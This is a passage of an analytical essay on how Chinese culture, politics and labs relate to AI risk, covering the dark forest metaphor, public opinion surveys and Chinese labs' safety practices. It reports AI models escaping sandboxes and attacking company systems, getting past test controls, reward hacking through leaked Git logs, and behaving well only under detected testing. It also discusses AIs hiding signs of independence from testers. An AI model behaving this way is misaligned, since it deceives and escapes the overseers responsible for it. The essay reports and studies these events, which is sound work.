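| Survival comes first | True of people, uncertain for the AI | Mostly true | Rarely true, since agents have tasks to finish |
| Nobody can verify intentions | Partly true, since an AI might deceive its testers | Partly true, despite spies and talks | Partly true today |
| The weaker side may suddenly leap ahead | True if AI can rapidly improve itself | Possible | Unlikely during one encounter |
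| Messages take too long | False | False | False |
| Both sides can hide | Only the AI could | States can't, though secret projects can | True |
| A first strike usually works | True for people early on, perhaps for the AI later | Doubtful between nuclear powers | Doubtful if owners keep backups |

The dark forest theory is most worrying for people facing a superintelligence. In Ou's second simulation, the strong attacked the weak because they lost little by doing so. People can easily switch off a weak AI, but a superintelligence might one day be able to remove people just as easily. That is a reason to deal with a dangerous system early.

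But AI developers have options that Luo Ji lacks. Civilisations in the forest develop separately, whereas developers choose what an AI learns from, test it thousands of times and can retrain it. They can also restart a model they shut down by mistake. A policy of deleting any AI that shows signs of independence could backfire, since it would give an AI that wanted to survive a reason to hide those signs.

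Rival states know each other's location and can talk within minutes. Americans who say they can't slow down unless China does usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, where racing is better for each side whatever the other does. In Ou's model, two civilisations that have met play a stag hunt, where each would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Reassurance can solve a stag hunt, but governments in a prisoner's dilemma also need a way to punish cheating.

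Matt Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China is real. But he doubts that superintelligence would give either country a "decisive strategic advantage", such as the power to disable the other's nuclear weapons. He says nuclear security specialists find this hard to believe. If they are right, the loser of the race could still retaliate, and the case for striking first is much weaker.

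*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) models two groups that meet over many generations and finds that costly messages can prevent unnecessary wars but can also prolong a conflict once violence has started. If everyone sees the messages, the groups nearly always end up stuck in either peace or conflict. Governments therefore have reason to think carefully about when to make public pledges and when to use private channels, such as the one Trump and Xi agreed on in September.

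The dark forest argument for hiding applies to online AI agents better than the argument for striking. A shopping agent with its owner's bank details should reveal as little as possible to strangers, because some of them will be thieves, but it has no reason to destroy the other agents. Dam mentions open networks of agents as a place where nobody knows who else is present, and the unseen parties there include website operators and the police.

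AI agents might also become better than civilisations at proving their intentions. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes two programs that read each other's source code and cooperate only if it matches their own. Neither gains by changing its code. Current AI systems can't inspect each other like this, and matching code wouldn't help much if an agent could secretly run something else.

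A forum commenter replying to *The silent war*, a scenario in which AGIs secretly attack one another, points out that perfect attacks and perfect concealment conflict. An AI has to break into its enemy's systems to learn their weaknesses, and the enemy may notice. The enemy may also restore itself from backups, so a successful first strike might only delay it.

### Who in Chinese AI uses the imagery?

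People in Chinese AI know the trilogy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that Chinese AI researchers "have read the sci-fi". In 2021 SenseTime, an AI company whose software scans faces across China, made Liu director of its Science Fiction Planet Research Center (South China Morning Post's *AI unicorn SenseTime appoints Three-Body Problem author Liu Cixin as director* (2021)). The post seems to have been about an "immersive" science fiction project, and nothing suggests that Liu advised SenseTime on safety.

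Most documented uses draw on other images from the books. Trisolarans can see one another's thoughts, so they can't lie. To defeat them, Earth appoints "Wallfacers", who keep their plans only in their heads because alien spies can overhear everything else. *The Paradox of Wall-Facers and Transparent Minds in the LLM Era* (Ou, 2026) applies both ideas to language models. The comparison is natural because a model that writes out its reasoning for a monitor resembles a Trisolaran, and one that plans without writing anything down resembles a Wallfacer.

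Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, compares the Trisolarans with ChatGPT for another reason in *ChatGPT 时代我们的“脸面”何在* (2023). Xu argues that human social life depends on faces, which show some of what a person thinks and conceal the rest. The Trisolarans can see each other's thoughts, so they have no use for faces. Xu says ChatGPT has no face either, because its training removes the names of the people whose knowledge it uses. He fears that this will harm a scientific culture built on personal reputation.

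Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, three of the scientists who warn about AI risk, don't use the dark forest in their arguments in the 2026 post. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek compared a bad future to *Cyberpunk 2077*. Someone in a Chinese lab has no doubt called the industry a dark forest, but a casual remark like that is no better evidence of company policy than an American engineer's joke about *The Terminator*.

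### Liu Cixin on AI

Liu is fonder of AI than readers of his novels might expect. According to Quin, he said in 2023 that ChatGPT would affect society but wouldn't lead to AI ruling humans as in science fiction. By March 2026 he was less reassuring. In a public conversation printed in *Science Writing Review* (2026), the investor Mi Lei asked him whether AI would make humans obsolete. Liu said there were signs of it. He said people might first hand over repetitive work and minor powers, then more important decisions, until AI had taken over much or even most of what they do.

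He doesn't seem to mind. "I have a strong affection for AI," he says in People's Daily's *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (2026). He thinks humans evolved for life on Earth and will never spread through the universe on their own, but that AI could carry on what they began. "That future may not belong to humans," he says, "but it will still be meaningful." Liu thinks the usual picture of a singularity, in which AI suddenly surpasses people, is too simple. He expects people to have many ways to protect themselves and thinks they may merge with AI.

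According to *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization* (Chen, 2026), Liu made a darker remark in the same interview. He compared AI to an alien and said that if it passes the singularity while humans stay as they are, survival becomes the first question. This is close to the first axiom of cosmic sociology, but he didn't recommend a first strike.

If Liu's future has no people in it, he is looking forward to what is usually defined as an existential catastrophe, which many effective altruists are trying to prevent. Huang Tiejun has imagined a gentler version, in which AGI expands into space while humans "watch over" the Earth. Neither vision depends on the dark forest theory, and both men seem more excited by what AI might achieve than afraid of it.

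Liu also told People's Daily that he might now hesitate over some of the trilogy's darker themes. He put them in to hold readers' attention, and people took them for a theory of the world. He feels he has "lit a fire that now burns beyond my control".

### Foreign readers

Whitman Cobb's *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice* (2021), published in an American military journal, analyses four strategies from the trilogy as evidence that Chinese strategic thinking differs systematically from Western thinking. Yang reports that Liu, speaking to an audience in 2025, rejected the related idea that the books succeeded abroad because they offer a science-fiction view of China.

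The dark forest is particularly poor evidence of a Chinese way of thinking. Ou traces its logic to Thomas Hobbes and the American economist Thomas Schelling, who described the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in 1960. American students can learn about deterrence from *"The Three-Body Problem" and International Relations* (2026), a collection by scholars who find the trilogy useful because its problems are familiar.

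Chinese readers also disagree about the trilogy. Some use its plots to interpret world politics, while *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival* (2023) reports that Chinese critics have accused it of social Darwinism, misogyny and totalitarian tendencies. The chip controls explain better than the novels do why Beijing suspects that American warnings about AI are a form of containment.

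### Iain M. Banks and the Western labs

Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, thinks fiction matters more in the West, though he called this "sort of a hot take". He told Thompson that the people building AI there grew up on stories about a utopia after AGI and believe they are now building it. His example is *The Player of Games* by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, in which superintelligent machines look after people who have everything they need.

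There is some evidence that Iain M. Banks's novels influenced the founders of Western AI labs. Elon Musk named SpaceX's landing platforms after spaceships in the novels, and Dario Amodei discussed *The Player of Games* in his 2024 essay on how AI could improve the world. But people often cite a favourite book to explain what they already want. And while the novels may have given founders a picture of success, they can't explain why Amodei and Shane Legg also feared catastrophe, since Banks's machines are mostly kind.

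The influence of Yudkowsky's essays, which won over the investor Jaan Tallinn, is better documented than that of Banks's or Liu's novels. No one has similarly traced a lab's decisions to one of those novels.

If anything, Chinese labs do the opposite of civilisations in the dark forest, which hide to survive. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba have all published models that anyone, including rivals, can download. The theory is a bad guide to their behaviour because they have commercial reasons to publish, and a company that reveals its work doesn't risk annihilation.

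The trilogy is the best-known science fiction in Chinese and is mostly about extinction, so Chinese engineers have been encouraged to imagine it. Yet technicians at Moonshot and DeepSeek told visitors that they worried more about jobs. The trilogy may not have made them worry about their own labs' AI because its main danger comes from strangers. An engineer who took it seriously would worry about a rival's AI first.

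## Is Chinese optimism about AI cultural or political?

Liu Cixin's fondness for AI is common in China. In most surveys that include the country, its people are among the most hopeful in the world about the technology. Results from other countries suggest that fast-growing incomes and trust in government explain this better than the cause some writers propose, an old Chinese way of thinking about nature and the end of the world. However, most of the surveys didn't include questions about the dangers that worry effective altruists and rationalists.

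### Nature and the last day

The cultural argument has two parts. The first is that Chinese thinkers never set technology against nature as Europeans did, so they see a thinking machine as one more thing in a world that always changes. The second is that Christians, Jews and Muslims expect a last day and can easily imagine AI bringing it about, while Confucians and Daoists expect no such day. A Chinese engineer would then hear the warning that AI may kill everyone as a foreign religious belief.

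Song Bing explains Chinese philosophers' calm in a similar way. Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, gives a careful version of the first part of this argument in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016). He argues that traditional Chinese thinkers saw tools and the moral order of the cosmos as belonging together. But he thinks this unity broke down after the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, when China began to adopt Western technology to defend itself. If he is right, engineers in Hangzhou today have inherited little of it.

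The second part is historically wrong. A Daoist scripture from around the early fifth century predicted that plague and flood would destroy the wicked before a saviour arrived. Chinese rebels repeatedly claimed that the future Buddha, Maitreya, was about to appear. In December 2012 the police detained about a thousand members of a Christian sect, many for spreading the message that the world was about to end. In most of these prophecies a better world follows the destruction, as it does in the Book of Revelation.

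The arrests suggest a political reason why people in China hear little about the end of the world. Chinese rulers have associated prophecies of apocalypse with rebellion since at least 184 CE, when the Yellow Turbans rose against the Han dynasty in the name of a new heaven.

Kaiser Kuo, who hosts the Sinica Podcast and used to work for the search company Baidu, makes a more modern cultural argument in the World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise*. He thinks China is in a "Star Trek" phase, when people expect technology to improve their lives and strengthen their country, while the West has moved on to the gloom of the television series *Black Mirror*. He points to the high standing of engineers, early coding lessons and local governments' campaigns to teach people about AI.

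Two of Kuo's three examples are largely government policy. Kuo also writes that hope in machines "has not yet curdled into cynicism" in China, which suggests the optimism may be temporary. His account is therefore compatible with the idea that economic growth or the state made people optimistic.

Several of China's most senior computer scientists fear losing control of AI. *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026) therefore overgeneralizes when it reports that people in China regard this fear as a purely American problem.

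### What people tell pollsters

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the polling firm Ipsos has surveyed people about AI every year since 2022, though the countries vary. Ipsos asks them whether they agree that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks.

| Country | Share who agreed | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 83% | 2024 |
| Indonesia | 80% | 2024 |
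| Thailand | 77% | 2024 |
| India | 71% | 2022 |
| South Korea | 62% | 2022 |
| Japan | 42% | 2022 |
| Canada | 40% | 2024 |
| United States | 39% | 2024 |
| Netherlands | 36% | 2024 |

In 2022 the figures were 78% in China and 35% in the United States, so the gap hardly changed in two years. The public relations firm Edelman found an even wider gap when it polled five countries in late 2025. In China 87% said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. People in China also seem willing to try risky AI products. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a short-lived craze for the AI agent OpenClaw that drew in people with no technical background.

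Ipsos surveys people online, and it warns that its samples in China and several poorer countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. That makes the Chinese figure less reliable, but the bias would have to be very large to explain the gap. If the sample represented only half of Chinese adults, and nobody in the other half thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks, the national figure would still be about 42%, slightly above the American one.

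Chinese respondents may also give the answers they think the authorities want. In a study published in 2024, Erin Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this on a much more sensitive question, support for the Communist Party. Over 90% of people expressed support when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did when the method hid individual answers. Subtracting 40 points from the Chinese figure for AI would leave 43%, again above the American figure. Chinese people would be less hopeful than Americans only if both biases were close to their worst.

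A bigger problem is that the question is about products and services. Many people in the two movements think, roughly, that chatbots do more good than harm and that a future AI might kill everyone. Yudkowsky set out to build superintelligence before he came to fear it, and Dario Amodei has written at length about how AI could cure diseases and end poverty. Enthusiasm for technology helped produce the Western worry about AI risk, so it can't by itself explain why the movements are missing from Chinese labs.

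### Five explanations and their predictions

Culture is one of at least five possible reasons for the optimism, and each predicts something different about who should be hopeful.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Inherited culture | Similar hopes in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Japan, and little change over time |
| Rising incomes | High hopes wherever incomes have grown quickly, whatever people's religion |
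| State promotion and limits on criticism | Less hope in anonymous answers and among Chinese people abroad |
| Confidence that the state can switch AI off | High hopes wherever people trust their government to regulate AI |
| Distance from the frontier | Little worry in countries without leading labs, and more in China as its models catch up |

### The neighbours

South Korea and Japan both have long Confucian and Buddhist traditions, but 62% of South Koreans and only 42% of Japanese people agreed with Ipsos's statement. This gap is weaker evidence against the cultural argument than it looks, because Japanese respondents seem reluctant to agree with anything about AI, including that it makes them nervous. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) covers eight statements from the 2025 survey, on subjects from excitement to nervousness, and Japan's agreement rates are among the lowest for all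 eight.

The Pew Research Center avoided this problem in 2025 by asking people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, or equally both. Only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned, compared with about half of Americans. That fits the idea of a shared East Asian outlook. But more than a quarter of South Koreans are Christians, and many of them grew up with the Book of Revelation, so unfamiliarity with Christian stories about the end of the world may not explain their low concern.

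Indonesia is harder to explain with the cultural argument. Nearly nine in ten Indonesians are Muslim, and Islam teaches that the world will end in a day of judgement, yet Indonesians are almost as hopeful about AI as people in China. So people can believe in an apocalypse without expecting AI to cause one.

Taiwan and Hong Kong would be the best places to test the argument, because they share many traditions with mainland China but have had very different governments. Neither was in the Ipsos surveys or Pew's 2025 survey. About three-quarters of Singapore's citizens are ethnic Chinese, but Singapore also has an effective government that promotes AI heavily, so optimism there would fit several explanations.

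### Incomes and growth

Since 1980, inflation-adjusted output per person has grown more than twentyfold in China and roughly doubled in the United States. A sixty-year-old in Hangzhou may have grown up without a telephone and now pays for vegetables with a smartphone. People who have lived through such changes have good reason to expect that the next technology will help too.

The international surveys of 2026 mostly fit this explanation. Pew polled 37 countries, and concern about AI was especially widespread in the high-income ones (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). People in those countries were also more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). The research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China, and found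 the most pessimism in advanced economies (GZERO Media, 2026).

Gallup also polled 37 countries but found more optimism. In 34 of them, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, still found high levels of worry in Western countries. On this evidence, most of the world is fairly optimistic about AI, with China among the most optimistic countries and the West as the exception.

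Growth may matter more than wealth. South Korea is rich, but few of its people are mainly worried about AI, and its output per person is about eight times what it was in 1980. In Pew's 2025 survey, Italy, Greece and Brazil were among the most worried countries. Brazil is much poorer than the other two, but incomes in all three have grown little since about 2010.

Some countries don't fit the growth explanation. The American economy has grown faster than Italy's, yet Americans are just as worried about AI as Italians. India is growing quickly, but Stanford HAI reports that nervousness about AI rose more there between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed. If the growth explanation is right, Chinese optimism should fade once growth slows or AI starts to take people's jobs, as some staff at Chinese labs already fear it will.

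### The state's influence

The Chinese government has promoted AI as a national priority since 2017. It also limits criticism but hasn't banned frightening news about AI. In September 2026, a state-run news site carried a Global Times report (translated by Cowhig) that three Anthropic researchers feared runaway AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

Censorship can't be a general explanation for optimism about AI, because people in South Korea and Indonesia are hopeful too and have much freer media. State promotion of AI is harder to rule out. A government that puts AI in schools and praises its engineers may make people sincerely optimistic, and an anonymous survey wouldn't show that their optimism came from the state.

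Comparing the fears of Chinese researchers abroad with those of colleagues at home could help separate the influence of politics from that of upbringing, but no published survey seems to have done this. The best-known researchers abroad disagree. Dawn Song, who studied at Tsinghua and teaches at Berkeley, joined Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton in warning that AI could cause human extinction. Fei-Fei Li, who moved from China to America as a teenager and teaches at Stanford, has said she worries more about AI's effects on society. Yao spent thirty years in America but gave his bluntest warnings after returning to China.

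### The off switch

People may also be calm because they trust the government to step in. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's initial public offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Anyone who remembers this could reasonably expect the government to stop a dangerous AI company too.

The surveys offer some support for the idea that trust in regulation makes people more optimistic about AI. Stanford HAI reports that on average 54% of people across the countries surveyed trust their own government to regulate AI, compared with 81% in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia. In the United States, 41% expect federal regulation not to go far enough and 27% expect it to go too far. But causation could run the other way, since people who like AI may be more easily satisfied with the rules for it.

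Whether such confidence is justified depends on the danger. Officials can cut the power to a data centre in Guizhou, but they can't recall the open models that all four main Chinese labs have released.

### Eric Xu and the frontier

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, suggested in 2026 that Chinese AI may not be advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so they could feel the risks too, though he also wanted balance. Thorbecke, who quotes the remark from Reuters, thinks speeding up is the wrong answer for both countries.

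Huawei sells AI chips and benefits when Chinese labs move fast, but Xu could still be right about why they worry less. If a lab's model can't break out of a test, the lab has no such incident to investigate. That explanation was already weakening when he spoke, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got past a test's controls in August. Thorbecke also cites an American firm, Frontier Security, that caught the model exploiting a loophole during cybersecurity tests.

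A country's distance from the AI frontier doesn't explain its public opinion about AI. Greece has no leading AI lab, yet about half of its people are mainly concerned about AI. South Korea has much stronger AI companies, and a much smaller share of its people are worried.

It explains officials' views better. In September 2026, the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework noted a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and called for vigilance in case AI escaped human control. By then Chinese models were within months of the best American ones. But that summer's incidents at American labs would have alarmed officials anywhere, so the timing doesn't prove that Chinese progress caused the warning.

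The American figures also show that opinion can change quickly without any change in culture. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share rose to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT had spread, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT seems to have moved American opinion more than the three years of major AI progress that followed, and a similar event could shift opinion in China.

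### How Chinese leaders changed their minds about climate change

Many Chinese officials used to treat climate change as a foreign demand. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Kyle Chan (2026) argues that Chinese leaders now sincerely believe in the danger and that this holds lessons for AI.

China joined the UN's climate panel when it began in 1988, but for years it resisted binding limits on its emissions. Its factories often needed 10% to 20% more electricity than the grid could supply at peak times, and its leaders thought the countries that had caused the problem should pay for it. Some Chinese commentators even described climate policy as a "low-carbon conspiracy" to slow China's development. American calls to slow down AI now meet with much the same suspicion.

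Chan places the turning point in the second half of the 2000s. After a four-year study, twelve government agencies reported in 2006 that climate change already threatened China's food supply and ecosystems. In a 2007 speech, President Hu Jintao still said that rich countries should cut emissions first and that poor ones had to prioritize economic development. But in 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan, and talk of a conspiracy stopped, though Chan leaves open whether censors stopped it.

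So official attitudes changed within about five years, while the country's philosophy and religion hardly changed. Chinese researchers had found the danger themselves and described it as a threat to China. Chan thinks officials could take large AI risks seriously in the same way, even if they never come to believe superintelligence is near.

Chan cites China's effort to move away from coal, which it has in abundance, as evidence that the belief is sincere. This is only partly convincing, because China still burns more than half of the world's coal and in 2024 began building more coal power than in any year since 2015. Its leaders seem to believe in climate change but to put a reliable electricity supply first.

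Climate policy also had an advantage that AI safety lacks. Solar panels and electric cars became huge export industries, so China could slow the growth of its emissions while getting richer, but nobody gets rich from delaying a model. If AI policy follows the same path, officials will probably adopt safety measures that help Chinese companies, such as better defences against hackers, long before they agree to slow AI development.

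Droughts and floods get worse over decades, and farmers notice them, but there might be only minor warnings before an AI that nobody can control did something irreversible. Still, the climate case suggests that a study by a dozen Chinese ministries of what a runaway model could do to Chinese hospitals and power stations would probably do more to persuade Beijing than anything written in San Francisco.

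## Safety work in Chinese labs without these movements

Chinese AI companies do safety work without effective altruists or rationalists, though less than Anthropic or OpenAI do. They seem to do it mainly because of government rules, concern for their reputation, and problems with their own models. Western companies with few ties to the two movements score about as badly on safety as the Chinese ones, so the movements may make a difference. But the labs with the closest ties also build the most advanced models, which could matter just as much to how much safety work they do.

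### Five to ten people

*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, November 2026) estimates that the main Chinese AI companies each have 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. CMLKevin and Sun run what they describe as one of the largest AI safety communities in China, and lab employees often take their courses. But they qualify the estimate with "afaik" (as far as I know) and don't explain how they reached it. They also want funding to place their own staff in the labs, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage of safety staff.

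If they are right, safety staff would make up roughly 2% to 3% of a company with 300 employees, the size one visitor reported for DeepSeek.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked companies how many technical staff their safety teams had. Zhipu answered "10+", for a team that works on immediate problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers, so there is no good Western figure for comparison. OpenAI listed eight areas of work, including interpretability and scheming, so it very probably has many more safety staff than Zhipu.

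CMLKevin and Sun heard from employees that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that companies consider delays too expensive. As a result, labs neglect faults in the practice tasks they buy to train their models. In two-thirds of the tasks that Xiaomi published for one model, the Git logs (records of earlier changes to the code) leaked information. A model can learn to look up the answer there instead of solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking. Labs have a commercial reason to fix this, because a model that cheats in training may be worse at real work.

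### Safety as compliance

Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the World AI Conference in July 2026 for the Asia Society, found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. They follow the government's rules, which are mostly about content, and already find them burdensome. They give little priority to loss of control.

Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make this worse, because a lab short of computing power has less to use for testing and is more likely to cut corners. They also wanted Washington to relax its restrictions, so they had an interest in making this argument. The argument is plausible for tests in which an AI agent works for hours on hundreds of tasks. But a company needs almost no computing power to write a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found both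 missing at Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Compliance can still slow a company down. Labenz reports in The Cognitive Revolution that regulators kept Chinese companies from launching chatbots for about six months in 2023 while they wrote the rules. Companies now deal with the internet regulator every week, and sometimes every day. In several Chinese apps, Labenz saw an answer begin to appear and then vanish, evidently because a separate monitor had rejected it. The downloaded model doesn't include that monitor, so testing the model alone won't show its effect, and people abroad who run the model without it don't get its protection.

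Chinese labs have been slower to make rules for themselves. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Zhipu and other companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. By July 2026 the Chinese signatories hadn't done so. Labenz's best guess is that both companies and officials regard setting standards as the government's job, an attitude the Future of Life Institute's reviewers call "complete passivity".

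The same reviewers also found that four Western labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

### What the companies and Shanghai have done

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments (covered in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*). According to China Daily, the AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated them. The commitments are voluntary, so companies can't be fined for ignoring them, though they risk embarrassment.

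The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in 2025, is closer to what Western labs have written. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia's Brian Tse called it the first comprehensive framework of its kind. A companion report describes tests of more than 20 models in seven risk areas.

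Paul Triolo, who also wrote about the conference for the Asia Society, thinks the laboratory is well placed to test other companies' models because it builds large models itself. But that also makes it their competitor, and there is little sign that it can demand access to a DeepSeek or Alibaba model before release.

A Concordia review cited by Labenz found that five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, though not with every model. Labenz's impression is that established companies such as Alibaba and Tencent do more than start-ups, perhaps because they can afford it and have more to lose if they upset the government. CAICT, a state think tank, also tests Chinese models and invites companies to register, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT has published most of its results without naming the models, so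 customers can't use those results to choose the safest one.

Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had held a live emergency drill within the past year and could roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. A rollback would work for Zhipu's own service but not for copies of its open models on other people's computers.

Start-ups have recently done more. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax held back some abilities of its new M4 model from the public version. During testing, M4 had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and attacked the company's own systems. At about the same time, in early December 2026, DeepSeek published a risk management policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The policy is too new for anyone to know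 whether it will delay a release.

ByteDance's new AI data and safety department may do less safety work than its name suggests. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), it grew out of a data team, and most of the work the article describes is preparing training data.

| Measure | Apparent motive | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry commitments | Reputation | Inferred from their voluntary, public form |
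| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | The public role of a state laboratory, and Concordia's mission | Tse's and Triolo's descriptions |
| Published safety evaluations | Regulation | Labenz's impression of the large companies |
| MiniMax's stronger internal security | An attack by its own model | MiniMax's account |
| DeepSeek's risk policy | Threats from more powerful models | DeepSeek's document |
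| Moonshot's removal of hacking data | Avoiding new risks from open models | Moonshot's announcement |

None of these companies is known to have acted because its founder fears extinction. Personal conviction is easier to see outside them, in people like CMLKevin and Sun, who announced their plan on LessWrong and compare it to harm reduction for drug users.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is the best-documented case of a Chinese lab deliberately making a model less capable for safety. Moonshot had noticed that its models got better at hacking with more training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company traced this to security material in the general data used midway through training and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning, where a model practises and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the material from both and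 kept the ordinary programming tasks.

It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. It succeeded on 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering.

That is a modest cut. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, and the filtering reduced that rise by about a sixth. Someone who downloads the model could also train it on hacking data again.

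Moonshot said it didn't want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old software. Moonshot's promise is weaker than it sounds, because the company could release a model that is much better at hacking next year if closed models have improved too.

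Moonshot may have had other motives. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot must have started filtering before then, since retraining a model of this size takes longer than a week, but it may have known the proposal was coming. It also had a reputation to repair, because British and American government testers had found in July that K3 helped with offensive hacking and that its safeguards didn't stop it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

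### Meta, xAI and Mistral

If a lack of effective altruists leads to weak safety work, Western companies without them should do badly too. The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough test. Its seven reviewers graded nine companies from 0 to 4.3, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Companies | Scores | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western, with close ties to the movements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2.66, 2.28, 2.01 | 2.32 |
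| Western, with weaker ties: Meta, xAI, Mistral | 1.32, 0.65, 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Chinese: Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | 0.88, 0.87, 0.47 | 0.74 |

A company's ties to the movements predict its score much better than its country does. Mistral, a French company, came last, although the European Union has some of the strictest AI laws. Labenz heard a similar ranking from FAR.AI, which tests how easily people can jailbreak models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were the hardest to break, Google's and xAI's were easier, and the Chinese ones were easier still. (Anthropic sponsors Labenz's podcast.)

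The index isn't neutral about what counts as safety. The institute has ties to the rationalists through Tallinn, and one of the index's six categories is existential safety. In that category, the three companies with close ties got a D or D+ and the other six got an F. Companies that publish little also lose marks, even if they do more in private. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral didn't answer the survey.

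xAI is also a poor example of a company untouched by these ideas. Its founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for more than a decade and once called a book by MacAskill "a close match for my philosophy". Yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. A founder's fears evidently achieve little unless the company also hires people to act on them.

A company can improve without many effective altruists, as Meta did. It rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, which covers loss of control. Legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe at the time, so Meta may have been treating safety as compliance too.

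### Money, chips and the frontier

Meta and xAI have far more money and computing power than DeepSeek, yet xAI scored only slightly higher. A shortage of chips therefore can't explain most of the gap with Anthropic, though it may explain why a Chinese lab runs fewer tests.

Distance from the frontier fits the scores better. Of the nine companies, the three with the highest scores also had the most advanced models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* says that K3 trailed the best American models at its release. Labenz compares Chinese start-ups to Meta a few years ago, when it was about a year behind the frontier. A company in that position can tell itself that if a model at its level were going to cause a disaster, a rival's model would already have done so.

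The index can't show whether having ties to the movements matters more than having advanced models, because the same three companies have both. The two overlap partly because fear of powerful AI was one reason people founded or funded those labs.

Between October and December 2026, Moonshot filtered its data, MiniMax withheld abilities and DeepSeek wrote a risk policy. There is no sign that any of them had hired effective altruists. The companies' models had become more capable, officials had grown more worried, and AI systems had broken out of several tests. Any of these could have prompted the new measures.

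The movements may still have helped indirectly. At Tsinghua, Labenz saw research presentations that credited METR, Redwood Research and other Western safety groups. One large Chinese technology company uses an AI agent to read and report daily on the American debate about AI safety. Chinese researchers published 57 papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). These researchers would have had less earlier work to build on if nobody in the West had funded safety research when it was unfashionable.

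If Chinese labs lose anything by having so few effective altruists, it is probably work on loss of control. Even a lab where nobody fears extinction has good reason to stop hackers from misusing its model, because customers and regulators will complain if it doesn't. They are less likely to notice a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of testing. A May 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* suggests that the problem isn't only Chinese. It said that safeguards against misuse were improving across the frontier models Concordia monitors, while safety against loss of control was stagnating.
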